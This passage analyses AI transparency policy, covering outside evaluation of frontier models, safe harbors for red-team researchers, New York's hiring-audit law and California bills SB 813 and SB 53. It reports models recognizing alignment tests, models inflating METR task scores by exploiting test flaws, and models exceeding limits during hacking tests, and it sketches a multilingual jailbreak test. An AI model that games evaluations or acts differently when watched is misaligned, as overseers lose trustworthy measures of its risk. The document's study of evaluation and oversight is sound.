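Comparing results within the 2025 edition avoids the problem of changing criteria. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that impressive capabilities help to sell a model, while an account of its risks could help people to sue. The gap fits the working group's argument well, because companies can evidently test their models and publish the results, but do so much more often when it helps their business.

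The index also shows that outsiders can get companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that made security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about how they protected their model weights from theft. By the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed such measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the index. But its researchers score disclosures and do not inspect companies' security, so the scores still rely on companies' own accounts.

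### When companies decide whether a rule applies

The working group took a lesson from New York City's Local Law 144: a disclosure law may fail if companies can decide for themselves that it does not cover them. The law regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

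About five months after the law took effect in July 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for the required documents from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other employers may not have broken the law, even though these numbers look terrible. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they described their hiring process. An employer with no audit report online might use no such tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad audit.

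The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a company has broken the rule because it cannot tell whether the rule applies. The city agency that enforced the law was not much better able to tell, since it depended on complaints and had no power to start investigations itself.

Employers had a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine was $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the tool selected each group more than four-fifths as often as the group it selected most. Lower ratios commonly raise suspicion of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept their audits private.

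Later evidence suggests that the city missed many problems. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. The comptroller's main result, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, was that city officials had found one problem among 32 companies where state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The auditors did not establish that all 17 were violations, but the difference is large enough to show that a second review is useful.

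The law did little for job seekers either. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, one of the organizations behind the study, concludes that applicants cannot be expected to find or use the documents. This is close to what critics mean by transparency washing.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the study as a warning against letting a company alone determine whether a policy covers it. They say such a policy risks failing because of "widespread null compliance." This stretches the term a little, since Wright and colleagues used it to describe a gap in public knowledge rather than employers' behavior.

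The comparison with frontier AI is only partial. New York has many employers, and the definition in its law depends on private hiring decisions. Frontier developers are few and mostly famous, and a threshold based on computing power is much clearer. But outsiders would still need to know how much computing power a company had used. In 2025 only IBM and Writer, an AI company that serves businesses, disclosed the amount for their final training run. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to use the most computing power. The working group noted that data center operators might be able to verify the figure.

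### Where the group relied on developers

The working group emphasized verification, but it took much of its evidence about rising risk from developers themselves. It used several of their system cards, documents that describe a new model and the tests its developer ran on it, to argue that the danger had grown since Newsom's veto in September 2024.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, which it reserved for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pathogens. It added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning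 threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

The group was right to take these warnings seriously. A company normally has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its product, so an admission of risk is more believable than a reassurance. But a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, which makes it imperfect evidence. The group had some other evidence, including a test by Jasper Götting and colleagues on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

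Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A model might therefore behave better in a test than in use, so a reassuring system card deserves more doubt. Independent evaluators would face the same problem. Verification can expose a company that misreports its results, but it can't fix a test that the model recognizes.

The group also considered using developers' own standards to decide which models the law should cover. It agreed with Newsom that training compute alone is a poor measure of risk, and suggested that it might work best as a first filter. Thresholds based on tests of dangerous capabilities seemed more promising, but lawmakers would have to know which tests to trust. Companies' safety frameworks set out how much risk they consider acceptable, and the group thought these might help the industry agree on common thresholds.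 It also suggested that developers that test their models before release might be excused from some later reporting duties.

Such a system could repeat New York's mistake, because a company that defines what counts as a dangerous model, designs the test and interprets the result can in effect decide whether it has any further duties. Bommasani and colleagues recognized this problem and wanted third-party audits to help make the standards more consistent. They also argued that outsiders could confirm the results of a developer's risk tests by repeating them, while claims about training data are harder to confirm.

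That would require companies to publish much more than they do now. Of the 13 developers in the 2025 index, seven disclosed what level of risk they would consider too high, and only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

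## What did the report want from outside evaluators?

The working group wanted outside evaluators to do more than repeat developers' tests. Bommasani and colleagues call third-party risk assessment "essential" because a company can disclose only what it knows. If nobody at the company has thought to check whether a model can help with a particular crime, even a completely honest company can't disclose the answer, but an outside evaluator might think to check.

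The group claims that independent testers have three advantages over a company's own staff and contractors: they are far more numerous, come from more varied backgrounds, and have no stake in the result. It discusses each claim in a sentence or two and provides no data.

### Scale, diversity and independence

Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in AI models, and no company could employ that many. They can find flaws that appear in ordinary use, for example in a language the company's staff do not speak. But most of them can only type questions into the public version of a model. Safeguards on that version can hide what the model can do, and limits on use can prevent testers from running enough trials for a sound result (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Public testers also start too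 late to influence the decision to release the model. Evaluators with the deepest access can examine a model's internal calculations and retrain it.

An outside evaluator who can read a model's reasoning traces, a record of its intermediate steps, can find evidence that public users would miss. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it gave the model reason to think that high scores might stop its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it was not hiding its abilities. Volunteers using the public interface would have seen only those answers, but OpenAI let Apollo read the reasoning traces too. In 52 percent of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). It found none in comparison samples. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy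 third party evaluations* (2026) treats this as a reason for caution about the good result.

Outside evaluators need money and equipment as well as access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be dangerous so that it could estimate what a malicious user could do. It asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it. Few organizations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. Large numbers of volunteers could not have replaced those few reviewers, though they are useful for finding unexpected flaws.

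The group argues for diversity because developers' staff often differ in background and location from the people AI harms most, and so have blind spots. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) support part of this argument in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study of twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, which a typical American laboratory could not easily have done.

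But Singapore and the United Kingdom led that exercise, and the published record does not show that Kenya ran any of the models. In the African projects, researchers who designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding or model access gained at most partial independence. Varied testers can therefore improve a test without having any say in whether it is repeated or who sees the results. Bommasani and colleagues do not distinguish between improving a test and having a say in those decisions.

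Independence is the best reason to want outside evaluators, and it is the hardest to combine with deep access. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. All of them sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Because of this contract, even an assessor who declines payment is not a third party by the group's definition. Evaluators usually need a contract to see a model before its public release. The group did not say how they could get early access and remain independent. A law could make this possible by giving evaluators a right of access, or by having a public body choose and pay them.

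### What should the public know about an outside test?

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that the public learn how much time outside evaluators had to test a model before its release, how much access they had, whether the developer paid them, and whether it restricted what they could reveal. Without these facts, people may take a brief test by a contractor who depends on the developer as proof that a model is safe.

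The details can change a reader's view considerably. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies' reports sometimes did not name the outside evaluators.

An evaluator may not be free to supply the missing facts. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the contract's own terms. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, and it says that payment never depends on the result. Still, an evaluator under such terms needs the company's consent to describe the restrictions it works under, so a disclosure rule would have to bind the developer.

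### FrontierMath and o3

The group's example is FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI developed to test AI models. Expert mathematicians can need hours or days to solve a single problem, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch used new, unpublished problems so that models could not have been trained on them. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25 percent. Earlier models had scored less than 2 percent, Fortune (2025) reported.

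That day the public also learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, someone Fortune identified as an Epoch contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. One of Epoch's directors apologized.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received only in time for the o3 announcement. The agreement allowed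 Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

Bommasani and colleagues describe the episode as Epoch's assessment of o3 before its release, but OpenAI ran the test itself, using questions it had hired Epoch to write. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not "vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the reserved problems. If academics who specialize in AI transparency could mistake OpenAI's test for an outside evaluation, ordinary readers probably would too.

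Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch's own results for the released o3, published in April 2025, were lower than OpenAI's. This does not show that OpenAI had lied, and BusinessGhana carried several explanations. Epoch noted that one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the other 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3, said the public model was different and used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had adjusted the released model for speed and everyday use.

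The group's four disclosures would have revealed the payment and the secrecy, but not why the scores differed. To understand that, readers also needed to know which version of the model OpenAI had tested, on which problems, and with how much computing power. OpenAI now recommends that evaluators report most of this. It cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which models performed up to 59 percent better when they could process ten times as much text. A test that lets a dangerous model process too little text can therefore make it look fairly harmless.

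### The "race to the top"

Bommasani and colleagues also expect outside checks to change how companies compete. If companies published their safety measures and risk assessments and outsiders verified them, anyone could see which companies fell short of the industry's best practice. Those companies would face more scrutiny and more lawsuits, while careful ones could point to a verified record if sued. Each company would then have a reason to match the most careful, which the group calls a "race to the top".

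There is some evidence for the early steps. Companies disclosed more about how they protect model weights after researchers began scoring them on it. Outside verification has started too. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

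It is much less clear that the public could spot a careless company. People would need comparable results to do so, and small choices by evaluators can change a result a great deal. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers excluded successes the model achieved by exploiting flaws in the test, according to OpenAI. If one developer's evaluator made this correction and another's did not, comparing their results would be misleading.

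The evidence on lawsuits is mixed. Tobacco companies paid heavily for concealing what they knew, but only decades later. Their case shows that courts can punish secrecy, but it doesn't show that courts reward openness. A company that publishes a worrying test result may give its opponents evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues also don't cite a company that improved its safety because outsiders had verified a competitor's. There is better support from other industries. Brundage and colleagues explain that manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, for certification when customers avoid goods without it. This works only if buyers care about the certificate. They also warn that if only responsible developers submit to audits, those developers bear the cost while careless ones make similar claims more cheaply. Auditors can also become too lenient when they earn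 most of their income from a few large clients, as illustrated by the auditing failures at Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting fraud.

The argument is therefore stronger for a rule that covers every frontier developer than for a voluntary scheme, which the worst company can avoid. Refusing might look suspicious, but not very suspicious while most developers refuse some kinds of scrutiny. The group did not go as far as concluding that the argument favors a rule.

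### Reporting flaws and using federal testers

When an outside tester finds a flaw, the group wants everyone who can help fix it to know. A jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. The group's other example is an image model that produces sexual images of children. The suppliers of its training data should check whether they hold real images of abuse, and companies that build products on the model should check whether their products also generate sexual images of children.

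Bommasani and colleagues want rules on which systems outsiders may test and how much notice they must give before publishing a flaw. They suggest that the channels for reporting flaws could later also take reports of harm from models in use. They also propose a safe harbor for researchers, since a tester who fears a ban or a lawsuit may report nothing. But they do not say who would run the channels for test results, or whether a company that receives a warning must act on it. Each additional recipient of a report could leak the flaw before anyone has fixed it, so a good system would have to limit who receives reports.

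In its only sentence on federal testing, the group suggests that states could use the equipment and expertise of federal AI institutions for standardized evaluations. This would save California the expense of building its own laboratory, and federal testing has produced results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* attributes "concrete improvements" in OpenAI's systems to work by the US center and UK AISI. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has also started a program that tests models on data developers have not seen.

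But California cannot order a federal agency to test a model or to share the results, and the federal center has since stopped publishing its research. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the industry. They would leave most audits to private organizations and have governments set the standards and punish negligent auditors. They add that this would keep any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI.

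### Were there enough evaluators, standards and access?

Some commenters on the group's draft doubted that outside evaluation was ready for such an important role. They argued that the field was immature and lacked agreed standards and a proper science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. Bommasani and colleagues recorded these objections without answering them.

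The field has grown since then. Researchers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and other organizations spoke at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group for independent evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

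Adding evaluators does not necessarily produce enough competent or independent ones. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had exceeded the intended limits during hacking tests at two outside partners, partly because of how the testers had set up their controls. Funding is also a weakness. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for evaluators "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund.

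The objection about standards has weakened the most. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, said that technical standards for these assessments did not exist. Later that year the evaluators' own forum released AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, this standard sets minimum conditions for access, computing power and time, and requires that evaluators control their methods and how they present their results. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of testing institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI expects the guidance to make different evaluations easier to compare. Willing companies can use these documents to learn what a good evaluation involves, but the documents do not require any company to allow one. Kalkar and colleagues still called the surrounding institutions "nascent" in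 November 2026.

Access has improved for a few evaluators. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo reasoning traces since GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are asked to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues object that the code does not define the word. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, expects access to become harder as companies tighten security.

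Placing evaluators inside companies should improve their access, but it makes independence harder. Disputes over what the evaluators may publish had already begun by November 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation will serve the companies if the companies set the terms. The commenters were right about the state of the field in 2025. Their evidence also supports legislation, since a voluntary system gives developers little reason to grant access they find inconvenient.

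### What the group left undecided

Bommasani and colleagues do not say who should pay for outside evaluation. Their definition of a third party seems to rule out direct payment by the developer, and unpaid volunteers can't run expensive tests. They also do not choose among academics, private auditors and government institutes, or say whether evaluators should test a model again after its release, though an evaluation soon goes out of date if the company keeps changing the model.

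Lawmakers elsewhere have since answered these questions in different ways, all compatible with the group's advice. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organizations that the Commerce Department licenses. An Ohio bill would offer evaluators a voluntary license, and Connecticut has begun a pilot program with up to five organizations.

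The group did not say whether the law should require outside evaluation. Supporters of mandatory audits could quote the word "essential", or the lesson from the tobacco industry that independent verification is "necessary to validate industry claims". The group also listed third-party assessment among the policies that a legal threshold might trigger, which suggests that it had at least considered requiring it of some developers.

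An opponent could reply that the group endorsed no bill and doubted the science that audits would depend on. The group's most concrete proposal for outside testing, the safe harbor, would permit research without requiring any company to commission it. In June 2025, Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, likewise described safe harbors as the group's way of putting third-party assessment into practice.

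The group switched between "evaluation", "risk assessment", "verification" and "auditing" without separating tests of a model from checks on a company's compliance. This made it easier for a supporter of compliance audits like SB 1047's to cite the general case for verification, and for Newsom's office to present SB 53, which requires no audit, as building on the group's advice.

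## Whom would a safe harbor protect?

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbor that would protect outsiders who test AI models. While they were revising their draft, California legislators were debating a different safe harbor, which would have protected AI companies from lawsuits.

### How companies deter outside testing

Chatbot users agree to terms of service that normally forbid certain uses. Companies write these rules to stop criminals and trolls, but the rules also prohibit much of what safety testers do, because testing a safeguard means trying to get past it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited such attempts. A company could respond by suing the tester or by closing their account, often without giving a reason or hearing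 an appeal.

Closing a researcher's account can end more than one experiment, since researchers use the same account for their other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator, suspended the most researchers. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users that if their copyright infringement cost the company money, "we're going to come find You".

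The legal threat is harder to assess. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. Software companies have threatened and sued security researchers. For generative AI, Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI, in trying to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed, alleged that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself rather than suing a tester, but a cautious university lawyer would notice the allegation.

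According to the paper, some researchers react by choosing milder topics, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing their results only with close contacts. Most of the research is on Meta's Llama 2 or OpenAI's models. Researchers can download Llama 2 and test it without risking an account, while OpenAI's models are capable, widely used and easy to access through its API. Many researchers are still wary of testing OpenAI's models, although the company often enforces its rules loosely.

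Longpre et al. based this account on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved. The paper is good evidence that the problem existed but cannot show how common it was. Longpre et al. also note that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they may have underestimated how many others never started.

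### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises, one of which was a legal safe harbor. A company offering it would not sue researchers who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorized under computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If somebody else sued them, the company would make it known that the researchers had acted in good faith.

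The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already protected some security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who qualified. A company with that power could withdraw protection from a researcher whose results embarrassed it.

A promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has lost access to their account, so the proposal also includes a technical safe harbor for accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

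Criminals can claim to be researchers to gain the protection of a safe harbor. To prevent this, universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, independent reviewers could examine account suspensions afterward. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that advance vetting would work badly if companies chose only a few partners or excluded their critics.

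To be protected, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. Protection would depend on this conduct rather than on credentials, so it could cover amateurs as well as professors.

The paper was released in March 2024 with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates. They asked companies to offer the same legal protection voluntarily, rather than asking legislators to require it, and to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications. Independent review would ease "the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators", according to the letter, which is quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). Leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage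 outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists published a memo arguing that few had done so.

Bommasani and Liang both worked on the California report and co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the working group's support for the idea is not an independent endorsement.

### The comparison with security research

The proposal borrows from computer security, where companies have long published rules for outsiders who look for bugs. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues want similar protection for research into any model output that a company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons.

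The comparison is sound on the main point, because in both fields outsiders find flaws that a company's staff have missed, and legal threats discourage honest testers more than criminals. But a security researcher can often examine a copy of a program on their own computer, while most leading AI models run on the company's machines. The company can end the research by closing the tester's account, so AI testers also need the technical safe harbor.

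Disclosure is also riskier in AI than in software. A software company can often fix a bug within 90 days, but a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so publishing it after 90 days could still help criminals, even if the researcher had warned every affected developer.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so its safe harbor cannot protect testers from criminal prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is illegal even to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, a safe harbor for this kind of testing.

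### An example

Suppose a graduate student suspects that a chatbot's safeguards fail in a language that few of its developers speak. She asks in that language how to make a nerve agent, and the chatbot starts to explain. One answer could be a fluke, so she needs to try a few hundred variations.

Suppose a student tests a company's AI model by asking it hundreds of questions about nerve agents, and finds a flaw. Without a safe harbor, the company closes her account when its filters detect the questions, though she also needs the account for her thesis. If she reports the flaw, she admits to breaking the terms of service. She might publish anyway, tell a few colleagues or drop the subject. If she stays quiet, the company may learn about the flaw only when someone with bad intentions uses it.

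With both kinds of protection, she reads the company's rules, runs her tests and reports what she finds. If the filters close her account, she appeals, and the company restores it once a reviewer confirms that she followed the rules. She can publish after the agreed delay, even if the company would rather she didn't. She loses her protection if she posts the working prompts on the first day.

The safe harbor would help the volunteers whose numbers and variety the working group praised, but it would do much less for evaluators who need early or deeper access. It would not require a company to let researchers test a model before its release, pay them or fix the flaws they find.

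### The working group's footnote

Bommasani and colleagues compared their safe harbor to the protection that cybersecurity testers receive, and wrote that it would "indemnify public interest safety research". Indemnifying people strictly means covering their losses, but the promises proposed in the 2024 paper only commit companies not to sue. The group did not say whether a law should create the safe harbor or companies should offer it, or who would judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

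A footnote in the final report says the safe harbor "affords protections to third-party researchers" and is distinct from proposals to protect others, such as developers. The working group lists this clarification among the changes it made to the March draft after further review and public comments.

The footnote does not name the proposals that might cause confusion, but SB 813 is an obvious candidate. Senator Jerry McNerney turned it into a bill on AI certification eight days after the draft appeared. When his office announced the bill, it cited the group's support for third-party assessment. It also promised developers that met the bill's standards "certain legal protections," which the group had not recommended.

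### SB 813 and the certificate as a defense

The March 26 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety standards and certify AI models and applications that met them. Certification would have been voluntary. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been an "affirmative defense to liability" in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

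An affirmative defense can defeat a claim even if the injured person proves everything the claim requires. A careless company with a valid certificate would therefore have won. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates this with a developer that gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from either company, because the bill did not limit the defense to developers.

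Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional government agency, whereas independent experts could keep standards up to date. According to the bill's findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would also attract investment and encourage developers to follow best practices. A voluntary scheme needs to offer companies some benefit, but the committee suggested that a certificate might be valuable enough without immunity if customers and government buyers trusted it.

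The committee's main objection was that immunity would weaken companies' incentive to keep looking for dangers. A company that can be sued for carelessness has reason to keep testing its product after release, but if it could lose its immunity only for intentional harm, it would have reason to avoid testing, because a record of known dangers could be used against it. The certifying bodies would also have competed for customers, which might have tempted them to lower their standards.

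The bill also did little to keep these bodies independent. Each body would have audited its own independence from the AI industry and sent the results to the attorney general, who could not have modified the body's plan. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these bodies and told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified.

The Consumer Attorneys of California probably made the best argument against the defense. A company can already tell a court that it followed good safety standards, and the court can treat this as evidence of reasonable care. A careful company therefore doesn't need a new law to benefit from strong standards, and an injured person should still be able to recover damages if the standards were weak. SB 813 would have made companies more certain of winning, but at the expense of the people they injured.

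Industry groups also opposed the bill, although it offered their members legal protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose the certifying bodies. The Chamber and TechNet, a technology trade group, also thought the bill gave industry too small a role.

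McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate under the May 1 version would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had exercised reasonable care. Only developers would have benefited from the presumption, and a plaintiff could have overcome it with admissible evidence to the contrary. In the committee's example, the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet company as usual and also pursued the developer with evidence such as test records showing that it had ignored a braking fault. This presumption might have changed few results, since a plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

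Fathom continued to promote the original exchange in other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported in October that Fathom was looking for legislators to introduce bills combining voluntary testing panels with some legal immunity. In California, McNerney rewrote SB 813 before Newsom signed it in 2026. A July summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists neither a defense for certified developers nor a safe harbor for outside researchers.

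### Testing in exchange for fewer reports

Bommasani and colleagues came closest to a developer safe harbor in their discussion of incident reports. They recommended requiring developers to report harm from AI models already in use and allowing users to report it too. They then suggested that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did "sufficient pre-market testing" and published a summary of the results. They did not propose immunity from lawsuits. They thought verified companies might reduce their "liability exposure", but only because those companies could demonstrate good practice.

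This would reward testing by removing a legal duty, whereas SB 813 would have rewarded certification by protecting companies in court. The group wanted the testing to be "verifiable", but it did not say who would verify it or decide how much was enough. If the developer decided, it could exempt itself from the rule. The group recognized this danger when it discussed New York's hiring law.

A more basic problem is that tests before release and reports after it serve different purposes. A developer might test a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, publish the results and then discover six months later that the model had helped criminals defraud thousands of people. The state would not learn about the fraud from the earlier tests. The group valued incident reports because they reveal harms that nobody anticipated, so it would be a mistake to give them up in return for tests of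 expected harms. A better exchange would let a developer that had tested its model well file shorter reports, but still require it to report serious incidents.

The group also mentioned that safe harbors can encourage people to report incidents. There is a precedent in aviation, where people who voluntarily report safety problems receive limited immunity from enforcement. Such a rule would protect whoever made the report, which could be a developer, but it would reward disclosing harm rather than excuse a company from doing so.

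### OpenAI's letter and the federal clause in SB 53

OpenAI proposed a much broader exemption while the Legislature was considering SB 53. In an August 11, 2025, letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to testing with CAISI, the federal center for AI standards.

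Lehane argued that overlapping rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer. He also pointed out that federal agencies can run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise, which a state does not have. This is a good reason for California to use federal test results, but a weaker reason to waive state law, because a federal test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks does not protect an employee who reports a danger or show the public how the company manages risk.

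The proposal would also have protected a company for signing an agreement, whether or not it complied. The EU code contained requirements similar to some that California was considering, but agreements with CAISI were voluntary, so a company could have replaced a legal duty with a commitment it could negotiate.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a similar but much more limited provision. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use it must notify the office, and the office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

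The alternative covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still meet SB 53's requirements on safety frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblowers. The EU code cannot qualify because it is not federal. A company's signature on an agreement with CAISI cannot qualify either.

The provision can even make a voluntary federal standard binding. Suppose a federal agency published guidance on incident reporting that was as strict as California's rules but carried no penalty. If the state designated that guidance and a developer chose to follow it, any failure to meet it would violate California law. But the federal standard need not require reports to the state, so state officials might have to rely on the federal government to tell them about an incident.

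SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred a company from revealing a test result, the company could presumably leave that result out of a public report but would still have to publish the rest.

Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks after OpenAI's letter. The timing does not show that the letter led to either provision, and OpenAI did not get the general exemption it had requested.

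A year later, OpenAI asked California for more regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents in which a model could break through another organization's security and expose confidential information. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always want fewer rules. The proposal concerns monitoring by developers rather than protection for outside testers.

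### Does SB 53 protect outside researchers?

SB 53 contains no safe harbor for researchers. It does not stop a company from closing a tester's account or limit lawsuits over good-faith research. Its whistleblower rules protect employees but not independent academics.

The working group wrote that "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" were key instruments for increasing transparency. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 repeat the sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. This suggests that the Legislature omitted them by choice, though it gave no reason in the findings.

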